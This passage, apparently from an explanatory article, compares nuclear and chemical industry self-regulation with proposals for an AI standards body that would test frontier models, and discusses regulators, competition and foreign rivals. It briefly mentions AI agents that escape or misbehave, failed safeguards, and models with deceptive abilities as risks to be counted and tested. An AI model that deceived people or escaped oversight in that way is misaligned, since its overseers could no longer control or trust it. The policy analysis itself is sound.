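| Companies | Few, and all joined | About 1,500, of which a tenth joined | A handful of leaders, some of them Chinese |
| Competition | Limited by regulation | Ordinary | Fierce |
| Who checks | Experts from other operators | The companies themselves | The companies, and evaluators they admit |
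| Penalties | Trouble getting insurance, or a report to the NRC | Expulsion, never used | None under the accord |
| Government in the background | A regulator that can close plants | A regulator for pollution law, but not for the code | No dedicated federal regulator |
| Effect of one company's accident on the rest | Shared costs by law, and shared distrust | Shared distrust | Probably shared distrust, but rivals may gain customers |

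AI comes closest to matching the nuclear industry's conditions in its number of companies. Victor argues in the Los Angeles Times that a consortium of a few American firms could control most of the frontier market. The two industries differ much more in how they compete. A reactor operator could show its methods to visitors from another utility without losing customers to it, but AI developers guard their methods, and Victor expects few to lend their best engineers as inspectors. He would instead hire the many engineers who are worried about alignment and pay them well enough to keep them.

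Safety failures are harder for outsiders to see at AI developers than in either industry. The law made every large plant publish its emissions, which allowed King and Lenox to show that Responsible Care was failing. No American law makes AI developers publish comparable counts of escaped agents or failed safeguards, so outsiders could not run the same study on them. A common standard might even make careless developers harder to spot, because membership makes good and bad companies look alike, an effect King and Lenox call a "smoke screen". That would weaken the market pressure Mark Zuckerberg relies on, because customers can punish a careless developer only if they can identify it.

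It is also unclear how far AI developers suffer from each other's accidents. A serious accident at one could bring strict regulation for all, as Three Mile Island threatened to do for nuclear operators. But a business whose AI agent misbehaves can move to a competitor within days, whereas a household could not switch to another company's reactor. A developer might therefore expect to gain from a rival's small accidents and have little reason to help prevent them, even though it would lose from a large one.

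### A standards body without a government

The leading developers do want something like INPO. On 14 July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a body to test frontier models for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Developers would fund it, but independent experts would hold most of the board seats. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the tests to sell in the United States. Hassabis based the proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises FINRA. This is close to the relationship between INPO and the NRC.

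OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an industry standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three were proceeding without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by early 2027. Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026) noted that the plan still used FINRA as its model but left out the agency that supervises FINRA. That would make the new body more like Responsible Care than INPO. It would also have trouble punishing members, since customers are already suing developers over an alleged agreement to slow down. Aidan Gomez, head of the smaller developer Cohere, has called the leading American laboratories a "cartel",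 according to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*.

Victor thinks the lack of a credible government threat may be AI's biggest problem, because companies in other industries regulated themselves partly for fear that the state would do it more harshly. But according to TechCentral, the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 model, about a month before Hassabis published his plan, had shown that Washington could switch off a leading model overnight. AI does lack a regulator whose reaction developers can predict. The NRC could support INPO because only badly run plants had reason to expect trouble. The US government has blacklisted Anthropic for keeping two restrictions on its model, while Trump has called warnings about AI "hoaxes". Under such a government, a developer cannot be confident that care will protect it or that carelessness will be punished.

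Foreign rivals are a harder problem for AI than they were for INPO. A badly run reactor abroad could frighten Americans, but it could not take a US utility's customers, so US operators lost no business to foreign ones by being more careful. Chinese AI developers compete with American ones. INPO later became the model for a worldwide organisation that helps review nearly every reactor. Hassabis wants his tests to cover every frontier model, wherever it was developed, but he has not explained how an American body would make Chinese companies submit theirs. TechCentral reports that Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, argues that security comes from broad access to AI, so he may not share Hassabis's aim.

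New domestic companies can also weaken self-regulation. SEJ reports that several nuclear start-ups are now reluctant to join INPO, although all the established operators belong. The start-ups did not live through Three Mile Island and may be more aware of the burdens of membership than of the accidents it helps prevent. Victor warns of a similar problem with AI, which will be harder to regulate later because more companies in more countries will have reached the frontier.

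He also doubts that any of the AI break-ins so far has been alarming enough to produce serious self-regulation. The nuclear and chemical industries acted only after a disaster, and the deadlier disaster led to the weaker response. Three Mile Island killed nobody and led to INPO, whereas Bhopal killed thousands and led, five years later, to a code that nobody enforced. Both industries also survived to apply what they had learned. Their records therefore cannot show whether competitors would accept inspection and penalties to prevent a first catastrophe, as red lines would require AI developers to do.
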